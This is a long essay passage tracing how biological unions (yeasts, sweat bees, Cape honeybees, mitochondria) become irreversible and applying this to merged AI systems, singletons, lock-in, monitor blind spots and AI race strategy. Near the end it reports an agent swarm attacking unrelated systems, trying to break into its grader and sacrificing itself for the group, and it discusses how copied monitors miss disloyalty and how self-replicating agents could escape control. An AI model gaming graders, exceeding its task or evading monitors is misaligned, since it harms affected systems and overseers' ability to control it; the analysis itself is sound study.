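Baker's yeast lives as single cells, but most fungi grow as hyphae, thin branching threads that spread through soil, wood or other food. Kiss, Hegedüs and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative genomics reveals the origin of fungal hyphae and multicellularity*, concluded from a family tree of 72 genomes that yeasts descend from fungi that grew as threads. Nagy, Ohm and colleagues (2014), in *Latent homology and convergent regulatory evolution underlies the repeated emergence of yeasts*, found that this reversal happened independently in five branches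 of the fungi.

Fungi probably became mainly single-celled so often because they had to reinvent little. Nagy and colleagues think that the ability to grow as a yeast evolved about 770 million years ago, in fungi that still grew mostly as threads. Each of the five branches later became mainly single-celled, probably through changes in the genes that control the switch between the two forms. Each branch also lost 3,000 to 5,000 genes, including many for digesting plants, but kept many of the genes needed to grow as threads. According to Kiss and colleagues, yeasts lost 35 to 46 per cent of the genes involved in building these threads, compared with 46 to 59 per cent of their other genes. Most yeasts can still grow as threads, or something like them, in some conditions.

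*The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria* infers that cyanobacteria also returned to single-celled life at least five times, and that one single-celled group later became multicellular again. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, researchers produced a return to single-celled life in the laboratory. They let a clumping strain of yeast settle for 45 minutes, kept the cells still floating near the top, and repeated this until they had a strain that no longer clumped.

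These organisms were much less integrated than an animal. Biologists know of no animal or land plant whose descendants went back to living as free single cells. In cancer, cells break away from the body's control, but a tumour usually dies with its host. The exceptions, such as the contagious cancers of Tasmanian devils, dogs and clams, survive only as parasites.

### Bees that went back to living alone

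A typical sweat bee colony has one queen and two to twelve workers. *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality* (Jones, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) counts two origins of such colonies among sweat bees, one fewer than the earlier estimate, and a dozen losses. After a loss, each female raises her own young again.

Sweat bee workers never lost the ability to breed, so any female can mate and reproduce if there is no queen. In some species, certain populations form colonies and others live alone. *Limited social plasticity in the socially polymorphic sweat bee Lasioglossum calceatum* explains that the length of the summer matters because a colony needs time to raise two broods, first the workers and then the young that will breed. Where the season is too short for both, colonies cannot form.

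Returning to solitary life also has genetic consequences. Jones and colleagues compared six bee lineages that had done so and found 443 genes on which natural selection had weakened. These genes can accumulate harmful mutations, which would probably make it harder for the bees to become social again.

Ants, termites, social wasps and the group that includes honeybees have never returned to solitary life, as far as anyone knows. In the early 1970s the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that social insects can pass a "point of no return", and he and Bert Hölldobler later speculated that they reach it when workers become physically different from queens. Ant workers typically have no wings and in many species cannot mate, so they could not found a lineage of solitary ants.

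*Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* gives evidence that this explanation, though plausible, is at least incomplete. Allodapine bees live in colonies that rarely have more than ten females, and in virtually every species any female can breed alone. By the point-of-no-return theory, some of them should have gone back to solitary life, but none seems to have done so in more than 40 million years. One African species had seemed to be an exception, based on a sample of eleven nests. The researchers collected 52 nests and found that about half contained several females, which bred more successfully than females nesting alone.

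They attribute this to the way allodapines raise their young. A sweat bee seals each egg in a cell with all the food it will need, but allodapine larvae grow up together in an open tunnel, and a solitary mother has to leave them unguarded whenever she goes out for food. The young of ants, termites and social wasps also depend on adults for protection. In some ant species the queen can find food and raise her first brood without help, and many species have lost the queen caste, so that any female can breed. Yet none of these ants has become solitary.

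The claim that castes are never lost still holds for the four main groups of social insects, but the reason is disputed. It does not hold for castes in general, since some thrips and aphids have lost their soldiers. A colony held together by its members' lost abilities will stay together even when they would do better alone, whereas one held together by continuing benefits could break up once those benefits end.

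### Escape without independence

In the Cape honeybee of South Africa, workers can escape the control of a tightly integrated colony. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which in most honeybees develop into males. A Cape worker's unfertilised eggs develop into females, so she can found a line of nearly identical copies of herself.

In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybee colonies north, into the range of another subspecies. The clonal descendants of a single Cape worker have since spread through the hives there. They enter a colony and lay eggs. The host workers destroy each other's eggs but not those of the parasites, which do little work. Eventually the host queen is lost, fewer bees bring in food, and the colony collapses. The remaining parasites then move to other hives. They have killed tens of thousands of colonies. The biologist Benjamin Oldroyd called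 the clone a "social cancer" in 2002, although unlike most cancers it outlives its hosts.

These workers have regained the ability to reproduce but not to live alone, since they need other bees to feed them and their young. Cuckoo bumblebees, which descend from social bumblebees, also depend on others. They have no workers of their own, so a female takes over another species' nest and its workers raise her offspring. When the parts of a whole depend heavily on one another, a part that breaks away seems more likely to become a parasite than an independent organism.

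### The cell that lost its mitochondria

The merger that produced the complex cell has also been undone at least once, through loss of the mitochondrion rather than separation of the partners. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. They searched its genes for the proteins that every known mitochondrion, however reduced, needs to import material from the rest of the cell, and for several other kinds of mitochondrial protein, but found no convincing examples.

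A gene may go undetected because it has changed too much to recognise. As a check, the researchers used similar methods to look for parts of the Golgi apparatus, another structure nobody had seen in this organism, and found many of them. Earlier research had found remnants of mitochondria in a close relative, so the organism's ancestors almost certainly had mitochondria. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) reports no sign of mitochondria in three species of the organism's group, which suggests that the loss happened at least 100 million years ago.

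*Monocercomonoides* lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy by breaking down sugar outside any mitochondrion, as some of its relatives do. That would have left the mitochondrion with one essential job, assembling the small clusters of iron and sulphur atoms that many proteins need. The organism does this with genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria, which apparently allowed it to do without mitochondria.

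The host could replace what the mitochondrion did, but biologists know of no mitochondrion that has returned to life outside a cell. Mitochondria have too few genes to live without a host. Human mitochondria have only 37 of their own, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands.

### How a union locks

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this kind of trap *contingent irreversibility*. A unit that has long reproduced as part of a whole may lose the ability to reproduce alone, for reasons unrelated to why it joined. On this view, changes to their genes after the merger prevent mitochondria from leaving, so their staying does not show that the merger still benefits them.

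In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) modelled how quickly such a trap could form. Their simulated cells can live singly or in groups, and conditions sometimes favour one and sometimes the other. Such changes are a problem for new groups. In one experiment, snowflake yeast was 10 per cent less fit than single cells once researchers stopped selecting for fast sinking.

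In the model, the first kind of ratchet is a mutation that helps cells in a group but harms them if they return to living alone. For example, single cells might have a fitness of 1 in conditions that favour them, and grouped cells 0.9. A typical mutation of this kind lowers a cell's fitness when living alone by 0.03. It raises a grouped cell's fitness by about 0.03 in conditions that favour groups and by about 0.006 in conditions that favour single cells. After three such mutations, a grouped cell has a fitness of about 0.92 in conditions that favour single cells, while a cell that leaves the group has 0.91, so leaving is a disadvantage even in those conditions.

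The second kind of ratchet makes cells less likely to revert to single-celled life. While conditions favour groups, cells whose offspring often revert grow more slowly, so selection lowers the rate of reversion. In the simulations, this rate fell from one in ten divisions to about one in a thousand.

Each ratchet can trigger the other. If conditions change every ten generations, and single and grouped cells each have a 10 per cent disadvantage in the wrong conditions, a lineage does best by switching form at about a fifth of its divisions. If the grouped cells' disadvantage falls to 7 per cent, the best switching rate drops below one in a million.

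Nobody yet knows how common such mutations are in nature. The ratchets also need time to work. When Libby and colleagues started grouped cells at a disadvantage of 50 per cent instead of 10, the first kind of ratchet made no difference over the period they simulated. Some organisms would also be worse off with a ratchet. Slime moulds, for example, feed as single cells, so a mutation that kept them together would stop them feeding.

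### Could merged AI systems separate?

Michod measures a transition by how well a part would do if it left the group. The same test can apply to AI systems that have joined together, and for them it also helps to ask how long the part would need before it could operate and compete alone.

If a company running fifty copies of one general-purpose model split into two companies with twenty-five copies each, each new company could do the same kinds of work as the original, but less of it.

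Now suppose the company runs a system of five different models. One plans the work, one writes software, one has been trained on the customers' records, one holds the passwords for making payments, and one checks the others. If the company gives two models to one successor and three to the other, neither successor has a working system. Some of the missing pieces are harder to replace than others. A bank can issue new passwords in a day, and copying the records takes hours if their holder agrees. Replacing a specialist model could take months if the successor has to train a new one because nobody sells one.

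The fifty copies are also less independent than they look, because they need chips, electricity and an account that pays for them. If they run on a developer's private model, the developer can shut down both halves at once. A part can therefore keep all its abilities and still be unable to leave, and several things could make a merger hard to reverse.

| What binds the parts | Why leaving becomes harder | What could undo it |
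|---|---|---|
| Deleted backups | The systems that existed before the merger are gone | A copy that somebody kept, or training again |
| Shared infrastructure | No part has enough chips or power of its own | Renting or building more |
| Dependence on one supplier | The supplier can refuse to serve a part that leaves | A rival supplier, or a model with downloadable weights |
| Specialised weights | No part can do the whole job | Training or buying the missing abilities |

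The first kind of ratchet could also hold merged AI systems together, with money in place of fitness. Suppose two companies merge their AI systems because sharing saves them $10 million a year, but the market later changes so that separating would save them $10 million a year. If they have kept their old systems ready and a split costs $5 million, it pays for itself in six months. If they have deleted those systems and rebuilding them would cost $200 million, it takes twenty years. In that case they would probably stay together, although neither would agree to the merger if it were proposed again.

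AI developers could also deliberately make a merger irreversible, and do so much faster than evolution did. Two rivals that built a joint successor might each insist that the other delete its original system, so that neither could back out by returning to its own.

Without such a deliberate step, merged software should be easier to separate than merged cells. An engineer can restore a saved model exactly as it was, but a mitochondrion has no archive from which to recover its lost genes. Software can also acquire a missing function from outside, as *Monocercomonoides* did from bacteria, but deliberately and within an afternoon. And a general-purpose model can take over a specialist's job without a new body, whereas an ant worker would need a different body to mate and found a colony.

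Saved copies become less useful, though, when AI is improving quickly. If capability doubles every six months, a system restored after two years would still run, but it would be a sixteenth as capable as its rivals and unable to compete. Two merged AI powers could therefore become inseparable without deleting anything, unless they kept their separate systems up to date or could buy a modern replacement from someone outside the merger.

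## What happens to a global agent that has no rivals

Cooperation between two merged AI powers could decay even after they can no longer separate. The theory of major transitions gives a reason to expect this. Competition between groups is much of the reason cooperation within them is advantageous, and a group that has absorbed all the others no longer faces that competition.

### The last group

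In the earlier example of two groups, all members benefited from the cooperators around them. Cooperators had 0.2 fewer offspring than cheats in the same group, but they still spread because the group with more of them grew faster. Suppose the two groups merge into one, in which half the members cooperate. A cooperator leaves 1.3 offspring and a cheat leaves 1.5, so the average is 1.40. With only one group, the between-group term of Price's equation is zero. The within-group term is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05, and dividing by 1.40 gives a fall of 0.036. Cooperators drop from 50 to 46.4 per cent in one generation.

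The cooperators' share keeps falling, to 16 per cent after ten generations and below 1 per cent after twenty-five. The cheats end up worse off too, because there is hardly anyone left to exploit, and the average number of offspring falls to 1.01. Something similar happened to the bacteria in Rainey's example when the experimenters chose the surviving wells at random.

The arithmetic applies only to parts that differ from one another, multiply, and pass on their differences. Exact copies of one AI model do not meet these conditions, so whether a singleton needs rivals to stay united depends on what it is made of. A singleton made of people would be vulnerable because people also copy habits, and cheating could spread within a few years if others saw cheaters benefit.

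### Do people need an enemy?

The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun thought that success weakened ruling dynasties and led to their fall in roughly this way. New rulers came from the edges of existing empires, where people relied on one another and had strong *asabiyya*, or group feeling. Once secure in the capital, they became lax and split into factions, until a more united group from the edge replaced them. He thought a dynasty lasted about three generations of forty years each. Taagepera's median large state stayed above half its peak size for a similar time, about 130 years, though the match may be a coincidence.

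Peter Turchin, an ecologist who became a historian, simulated this in 2003, and the tutorial *Model 12* recreates his simulation. The map consists of small regions, each with a level of solidarity *S* between 0 and 1. On an empire's frontier, *S* grows at each step by *rS*(1 − *S*), where *r* is a constant. In the interior, it shrinks by δ*S*. If δ is 0.1, a region that stops being a frontier loses half its solidarity in about seven steps. An empire that covered the whole map would have no frontier, so solidarity would decline everywhere until the empire fell apart. But Turchin assumed this effect of frontiers, so the result shows only what would follow if he were right about it.

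Tests with historical data have mostly examined how complex societies arise, rather than whether they need rivals to last. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat, a database of past societies, to compare 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. This fits Turchin's argument in *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity*, which uses the Price equation to explain how competition produced large states. It does not show that states need enemies to stay together, since a society might need war to grow but not to last. The evidence is also limited. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found only eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which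 used Seshat.

Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, directly tested whether threats create unity in American politics. In Congress, the two parties once tended to speak more similarly about a foreign adversary during a crisis, but many recent crises coincided with greater division. Among the public, crises briefly narrowed the gap between the parties' approval of the president. Myrick also gave 2,500 adults intelligence reports about threats from China, but reading them did not make people less hostile to the other party. When other researchers repeated this experiment in 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, the warnings moved both parties towards tougher policies on China but again did not reduce the dislike between them.

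These results do not refute Ibn Khaldun, because a warning in a survey is a much weaker threat than an army at the border. But they suggest that people can agree about an enemy without becoming more united in other ways.

Rivals can also destabilise a state. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states survive by choosing loyal successors. As long as freer countries exist, such states have to expose future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously far behind, and those ideas can weaken the successors' commitment. Caplan therefore thought the great dangers were anything that helped solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government. An AI ruler that its subordinates could restore from a saved copy would solve the succession problem, and a singleton would be the extreme case of world government.

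### Repair, policing and exact copies

A body can stay in order without a rival nearby. Its cells repair most errors in copying DNA, badly damaged cells often kill themselves, and immune cells destroy some of the rest. These defences evolved because bodies competed, but a person alone on an island would still have them.

Policing also works in the one-group model. If inspectors catch a quarter of the cheats, and each cheat they catch loses one offspring, cheats lose 0.25 offspring on average and gain only 0.2 by cheating. Cooperators then rise from 50 to 51 per cent in the next generation. If the inspectors caught only a sixth of the cheats, cooperators would decline again.

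The body's defences against cancer eventually fail, and the disease becomes more common with age. Animal lineages last far longer than any one animal because each new body starts again from a single cell, and selection removes many of the bad starts. A singleton with no offspring would need another way to start again, and software has one because its operators can restore an earlier version.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman built on this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals exactly and to create institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years, plausibly trillions.

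The first step is storage. Suppose a model's weights fill eight trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day. The institution keeps several copies, compares them daily and corrects every bit by majority vote. With seven copies, the chance that any bit is permanently corrupted within a million years is about 10 per cent. With nine copies, it is less than one in a million, provided the errors are independent.

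Different readers can interpret even a perfectly preserved document differently. Along with the document, the institution could therefore keep the minds that understood its goals, and restart them when a new situation raised a question. This would work even if nobody could separate a system's goals from the rest of its thinking. Many AI systems could also check one another and replace any whose goals had drifted.

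Finally, the institution would have to survive attacks and disasters. If it held overwhelming power, no rival could overthrow it, and it could spread out to reduce the danger from natural catastrophes. Bostrom had already suggested that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

This is an argument about what is possible. It assumes that people or AI systems can build an AI that reliably has the goals they choose, which no developer can yet verify. Before the paper appeared, Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could settle the very long-run future. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called the idea of societies lasting billions of years a weak point in his case. The idea then rested mostly on his own brief discussion and some informal notes by Riedel.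 The paper gives it much better support, especially on storage, but systems that must act and learn pose harder problems.

### How correction could fail

Resetting the agents erases what they have learned, but if they keep it, they can drift apart, as in any fleet of copies. The singleton could instead learn in one place and send every agent the same update, which would keep them alike, but a bad update would then reach all of them at once.

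Those who expect goals to last reply that a superintelligence would seldom need to redesign itself. It might go through a few rounds of improvement, check each carefully, and then find little left to gain. Evolution by chance mutation would be useless to it, so it could suppress mutation and lose very little. This seems right about mutation but is less reassuring about redesign, because error correction can preserve a goal exactly without ensuring that a much more intelligent successor will interpret it in the same way.

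The monitors are parts of the system too, so something has to monitor them. Suppose nine monitors each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular kind of disloyalty. If their mistakes are independent, all nine will miss it in one case in a billion. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all nine will miss it 10 per cent of the time. Using different kinds of monitor would help, but it would bring back the differences that identical copies were meant to remove.

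Distance is another difficulty if the singleton spreads beyond the solar system. News that a colony a thousand light years away has become disloyal takes at least a thousand years to arrive, and a correction takes at least another thousand to get back. A disloyal faction that doubled in size every century would grow about a millionfold in those two thousand years. The singleton would have to send monitors with the settlers and trust them to act alone, so the colony's loyalty would depend on how well the monitors worked at the start.

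Finally, a ruler without rivals may not notice slow decline. The economist Robin Hanson raises this problem in *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, where he lists systems that tend to deteriorate. Changes to a large piece of software tend to tie together parts that used to be separate, which makes later changes harder, until it is easier to start again. Legal systems become tangled similarly, and older companies grow more slowly. Industries with many companies keep innovating, but those with only a few innovate much less. Hanson asks whether a world government would behave more like a competitive industry or like one ageing company.

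A later addition to the post cites Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for its first two centuries or so and then levelled off.

Most of those states and companies aged despite having competitors, but competition meant that something healthier could replace them. Similarly, Bostrom points out that neighbours can overtake or invade a badly run state, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and the example of other countries can inspire reform. A bad singleton would have none of these remedies. An economy that grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than it could would be about 10 per cent smaller after a century, and nobody could detect the loss by comparing it with another country's economy.

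Hanson thinks this has already begun to happen to human culture. According to a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones and then a single elite world culture. Cultures now change fast and rarely die, so little removes harmful changes except differences in birth rates, which take centuries to work. He calls this *cultural drift*. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that better government could worsen the drift by letting places manage with less competition, but that a competent government with well-chosen goals could reverse the decline.

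His example is *futarchy*, his own proposal for choosing policies using betting markets that estimate how well each option would achieve an agreed goal. In his Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might block rivals very well while humanity comfortably shrank towards extinction, which would reveal the failure too late for anyone to learn from it.

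A reader on Overcoming Bias asked why superintelligent AIs would be any less prone to harmful drift. Hanson answered only that most such risks apply to any of our descendants, not just AIs. Exact copying gives AI systems one clear advantage over human cultures because it removes accidental change, but it doesn't help them recognize whether what they are copying was a mistake.

Another commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that "drift" is the right word, since the change seems to have a direction. The commenter sees it as parts acting against the interest of the whole, and mentions policing from above, enforcement among equals and harsher competition between groups as remedies. A singleton would lose only the competition between groups, which it might be able to recreate internally. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. But for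 this to work, the singleton would have to let failing societies lose ground without letting a successful one become strong enough to challenge it.

### Does a lone agent escape selection?

People debated this question on an internet forum in 2026. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis, but argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have to keep translating that crude goal into the terms of an ever more sophisticated picture of the world, and could lose to rivals that didn't have to do this.

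The essay treats the possibility of a singleton as the strongest objection to its argument, since an AI with a foolish goal might need to win only once. It responds that the winner must still watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which require intelligence.

One reader replied that staying in control might not be that hard. A stable singleton might exist before anyone settled space and then find fairly similar conditions wherever it went. The author conceded that singletons might form more easily than the essay supposed, and proposed the word "Lonelyton" for a single top-level power with effective control but no guarantee of permanence. The author's examples included Rome and the British Empire, each dominant in a smaller world. All of them eventually weakened or broke up, and their parts went on competing.

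These examples are inconclusive because both empires had rivals. Rome fought Persia for centuries, and Britain lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany. The argument also treats a difficult task as if it were natural selection. Difficulty gives an agent a reason to become more intelligent, but selection requires variants that differ in how well they do. If a lone agent fails, no better version exists to replace it, unless its own parts have begun to compete.

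An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, assumes that they would. It predicts that the winning AI would remain alone only "until it fragmented into multiple competing AIs", and compares an AI's goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which the slightest disturbance will eventually knock over. The comparison leaves out the possibility that an agent could regularly check itself against a saved original and correct any changes.

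Fragmentation is more plausible if some of the parts can copy themselves. A comment on the 2026 essay objected that vast numbers of simple agents might beat a few very clever ones if they could replicate using few resources and copy useful tricks from one another. Like a tumour, such agents inside a singleton would not need a plan to overthrow it, only a way to spread faster than it could remove them.

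### Which singletons are exposed

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a future in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and says that a world government could in principle prevent this. Such a government could end competition between states, but its own officials, companies and software would keep competing unless it controlled that too. How much of this competition remains depends on the kind of singleton.

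| Kind of singleton | Can its parts evolve? | Exposure to internal decay |
|---|---|---|
| World republic or dictatorship run by people | Yes, mainly through habits that people copy | High, unless policing keeps cheating unprofitable |
| Universal moral code | Yes, because people can profess the code and break it | High if cheats are hard to detect |
| AI agents that copy themselves and learn separately | Yes, and quickly | Highest |
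| One AI that makes every part from a fixed, checked original | Hardly | Low, apart from mistakes in the original and blind spots that all its parts share |
| The same AI spread over many stars | More as its colonies learn and act alone | Rises with distance |

*AGI and Lock-in* best supports the fourth kind, which does not need rivals to stay united. It could pursue a bad goal for a very long time, because the copying that prevents its parts from turning against it would also preserve its mistakes. A more adaptable singleton could correct more of its mistakes, but it would have to let its parts learn and differ, which would expose it to the process in the one-group model.

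An exposed singleton might not collapse quickly. Carmel predicts that a society's control over its members grows gradually during a transition but disappears suddenly, so a decaying singleton might look secure until shortly before it failed. How long it lasts also depends on how fast its parts multiply. In the one-group model, cooperators fall below 1 per cent after twenty-five generations, which is about six centuries for people who pass on their habits only to their children. For AI agents that copied themselves once a day, twenty-five generations would take less than a month.

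## What follows for AI strategy

How long a singleton lasted, and how well it treated people, would depend largely on what its builders decided before it took power, because nobody outside it could correct their mistakes afterwards. People who expect one power to end up ruling the world therefore try to influence that power while it is forming, whereas those who expect several powers to last pay more attention to how to stop them from harming one another.

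### If one power is coming

If a single AI, or whoever controls it, will end up in charge, the most direct response is to race, since a responsible developer may want to get there before a reckless one does. A milder version of this reasoning is common in politics. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

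Speed and care pull against each other. Suppose a careful developer that takes its time has a 40 per cent chance of winning the race, and an 80 per cent chance of keeping its AI under control if it wins. Its careless rival would keep control only 30 per cent of the time. The world then gets a controlled AI with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50 per cent. Hurrying raises the careful developer's chance of winning to 70 per cent, but suppose it lowers its chance of control to 50. The total is now 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 44 per cent, so hurrying has made a good outcome less likely. If the rush lowered the chance of control only to 60 per cent, hurrying would come out slightly ahead, at 51 per cent. The case for racing therefore depends on how much safety work the developer has to skip. (It also assumes that the people in control, and their successors, would use the AI well.)

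Rivals could instead form a good singleton early, by agreement. Bostrom gives four reasons for wanting one. It could end arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to settle space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. It could stop one state or small group from using a breakthrough against everyone else. And it could change what competition rewards, if evolution were otherwise heading toward a terrible outcome.

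The third reason favours acting before anyone has a lead, because a group with a big enough lead might become the singleton itself. Suppose four developers each have an equal chance of ending up with everything. Agreeing to take a quarter each gives them the same average share as racing and removes the risk of getting nothing, so all four have a reason to sign. Once one of them has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will probably refuse a quarter.

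Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas other states remain when one state goes bad. He adds that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous while its opponents are still powerful, and that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous in some situations.

The remaining option is to slow down until people can choose the character of the most powerful AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger by studying them for an extra year or two. His case doesn't depend on expecting a singleton, but the extra time would matter most if one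 were coming, since nobody would get a second chance to choose its character.

### If several powers can last

People who expect plurality mostly want AI systems and institutions to keep one another in check. Evans and colleagues compare training models through human feedback, the usual method, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment*, which relies on roles and rules instead of the virtue of each agent. A courtroom works this way, whoever the judge is. Governments would have their own AI systems to check those of companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, while a court's AI tested whether the executive's risk assessments met constitutional standards.

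An auditor that ran on the same model as the system it audited would share its blind spots, just as a singleton's monitors would. Evans and colleagues also warn that policies designed to stop a single giant mind may target something that never exists. That is a fair warning, but relying on courts and audits carries the opposite risk, since they would be of little use against a system that could override them all.

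Others want to make attacks harder. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds AI research, recommends building systems from parts that can each do very little damage. Its example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Each program running on seL4 can use only the memory and other resources explicitly granted to it, so a hacker who takes over one program cannot easily reach the rest. Engineers have mathematically proved that this separation holds, and systems built on seL4 withstood a hacking test by the US military's research agency.

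The essay also suggests ways to cooperate without a central authority. People could have personal AI agents that look for and negotiate good deals, and that let other agents inspect their code to see whether they would keep their promises. Encryption could let several organisations train a model together without showing one another their data, which would remove one reason to put everything under a single owner, but this type of encryption is not yet practical for large AI systems.

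A commenter on the essay points out that having several advanced AIs makes it more likely that at least one has good aims, but also that at least one has bad aims. If each of four AIs independently has a 70 per cent chance of having good aims, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent, but the chance that all four do is only 24 per cent. So four AIs are much safer than one if a single good AI can protect everybody, but much more dangerous if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The AIs' aims are also unlikely to be independent, because their developers use similar methods.

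Müller and colleagues fear a takeover by AI that evolves. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that humans keep central control over AI reproduction, and that this control be "absolute and complete", since anything less would favour the systems that escape it. But a body that could stop every company and government from copying an AI without permission would have much of the power of a singleton. National regulators working under a treaty would concentrate less power but leave more gaps. Müller and colleagues also mention a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easy it is to control, so owners would often be tempted to widen those gaps.

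### Racing or building institutions

A simple example shows how much the choice of strategy depends on the forecast. Each outcome has an invented score from 0 to 100, based on the standards of whoever is choosing.

| | Consolidation is coming anyway | Plurality can last |
|---|---|---|
| Race to lead | 60 | 30 |
| Build plural institutions | 40 | 80 |

If *p* is the probability of consolidation, racing is better when

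60*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 20*p* > 50(1 − *p*), so *p* must be more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Someone certain of consolidation should race, but at 70 per cent building institutions is slightly better, with an average score of 52 against 51 for racing. Bostrom's view that a singleton is "more likely true than not" would not be enough to justify racing here.

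The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. Racing scores 60 in a consolidating world partly because the racer might win and build a good singleton. If that score is *R* and the other scores stay fixed, racing is better when *p* is above 50/(*R* + 10).

| Score for racing if consolidation comes | Racing is better if consolidation is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 90 | 50% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 45 | 91% |
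| 40 or less | Never |

A developer that expects to win the race and control what it builds would put the score near the top of the table, while one that worries about how little anyone can verify about a model's goals would put it near the bottom and might decline to race. So two developers can both be sure that a singleton is coming and still disagree about whether to race.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

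The example assumes that the choice does not affect *p*, but a race could make consolidation more likely. Investors and governments would put their money behind the few developers big enough to win, and smaller ones would run out of chips or sell themselves. A weaker power that was sure the leader would win would have good reason to join it early, while it could still get decent terms, so the coalition that might have restrained the leader would never form.

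Suppose consolidation has an 80 per cent chance if the leading developers race and a 40 per cent chance if they build plural institutions. Racing scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 and building scores 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64, so they would do better to build. But if they are already racing, an observer sees an 80 per cent chance of consolidation, which is above the 71 per cent threshold, and concludes that racing is right. The forecast is accurate partly because people have acted on it.

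One developer could not fix this alone. If it stopped racing while the others continued, the probability would stay near 80 per cent and its score would fall from 54 to 48. If the others were building, a lone racer would score only 42, compared with 64 for joining them. Each does best by doing what the rest do, a situation that game theorists call a *stag hunt*. (A lone racer might in fact gain a large lead over the others, which would make the cooperative outcome more fragile than these figures suggest.)

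In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls this kind of process "the manufacture of inevitability". He is writing about AI that surpasses humans at everything, not about singletons, but much of his argument carries over. He argues that when executives describe such AI as inevitable, investors fund it, researchers join the companies building it, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. Other approaches to AI lose money and staff. "The future narrows to match the prediction," he writes. He thinks talk of an arms race with China has a similar effect, because it makes cooperation look naive and restraint look unpatriotic.

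This explains how a belief could spread without being true, but does not show that it is false. As evidence against the belief, O'Sullivan notes that people have been promising since the middle of the twentieth century that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades. That record counts for less now, because Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

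Racing does not always reduce the number of competitors, either. If several developers stay close together, whichever one leads has little time to turn its lead into dominance. A race could also end in war before anyone won. The Foresight Institute essay warns that rivals might attack a project first if they believed it was about to take over the world.

Someone who expects consolidation can answer O'Sullivan that ignoring a real trend does harm too. If one power is coming, people who refuse to discuss it will have no say in how it works and will miss the chance to agree on equal shares. I think this is right, but the argument only requires consolidation to be likely. Anyone who hopes to shape the outcome already accepts that some of it is open, and should ask whether the number of powers is open too. Amodei (2026) takes a similar view of AI risk in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier,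 Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

### Rivals that agree to slow down

Amodei's proposals of autumn 2026 are the clearest recent attempt to get rival AI developers to coordinate while staying separate. He made them partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, tried to break into the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Shulman had predicted much the same behaviour for loyal copies, although here the group was a single swarm and no rivals had merged. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

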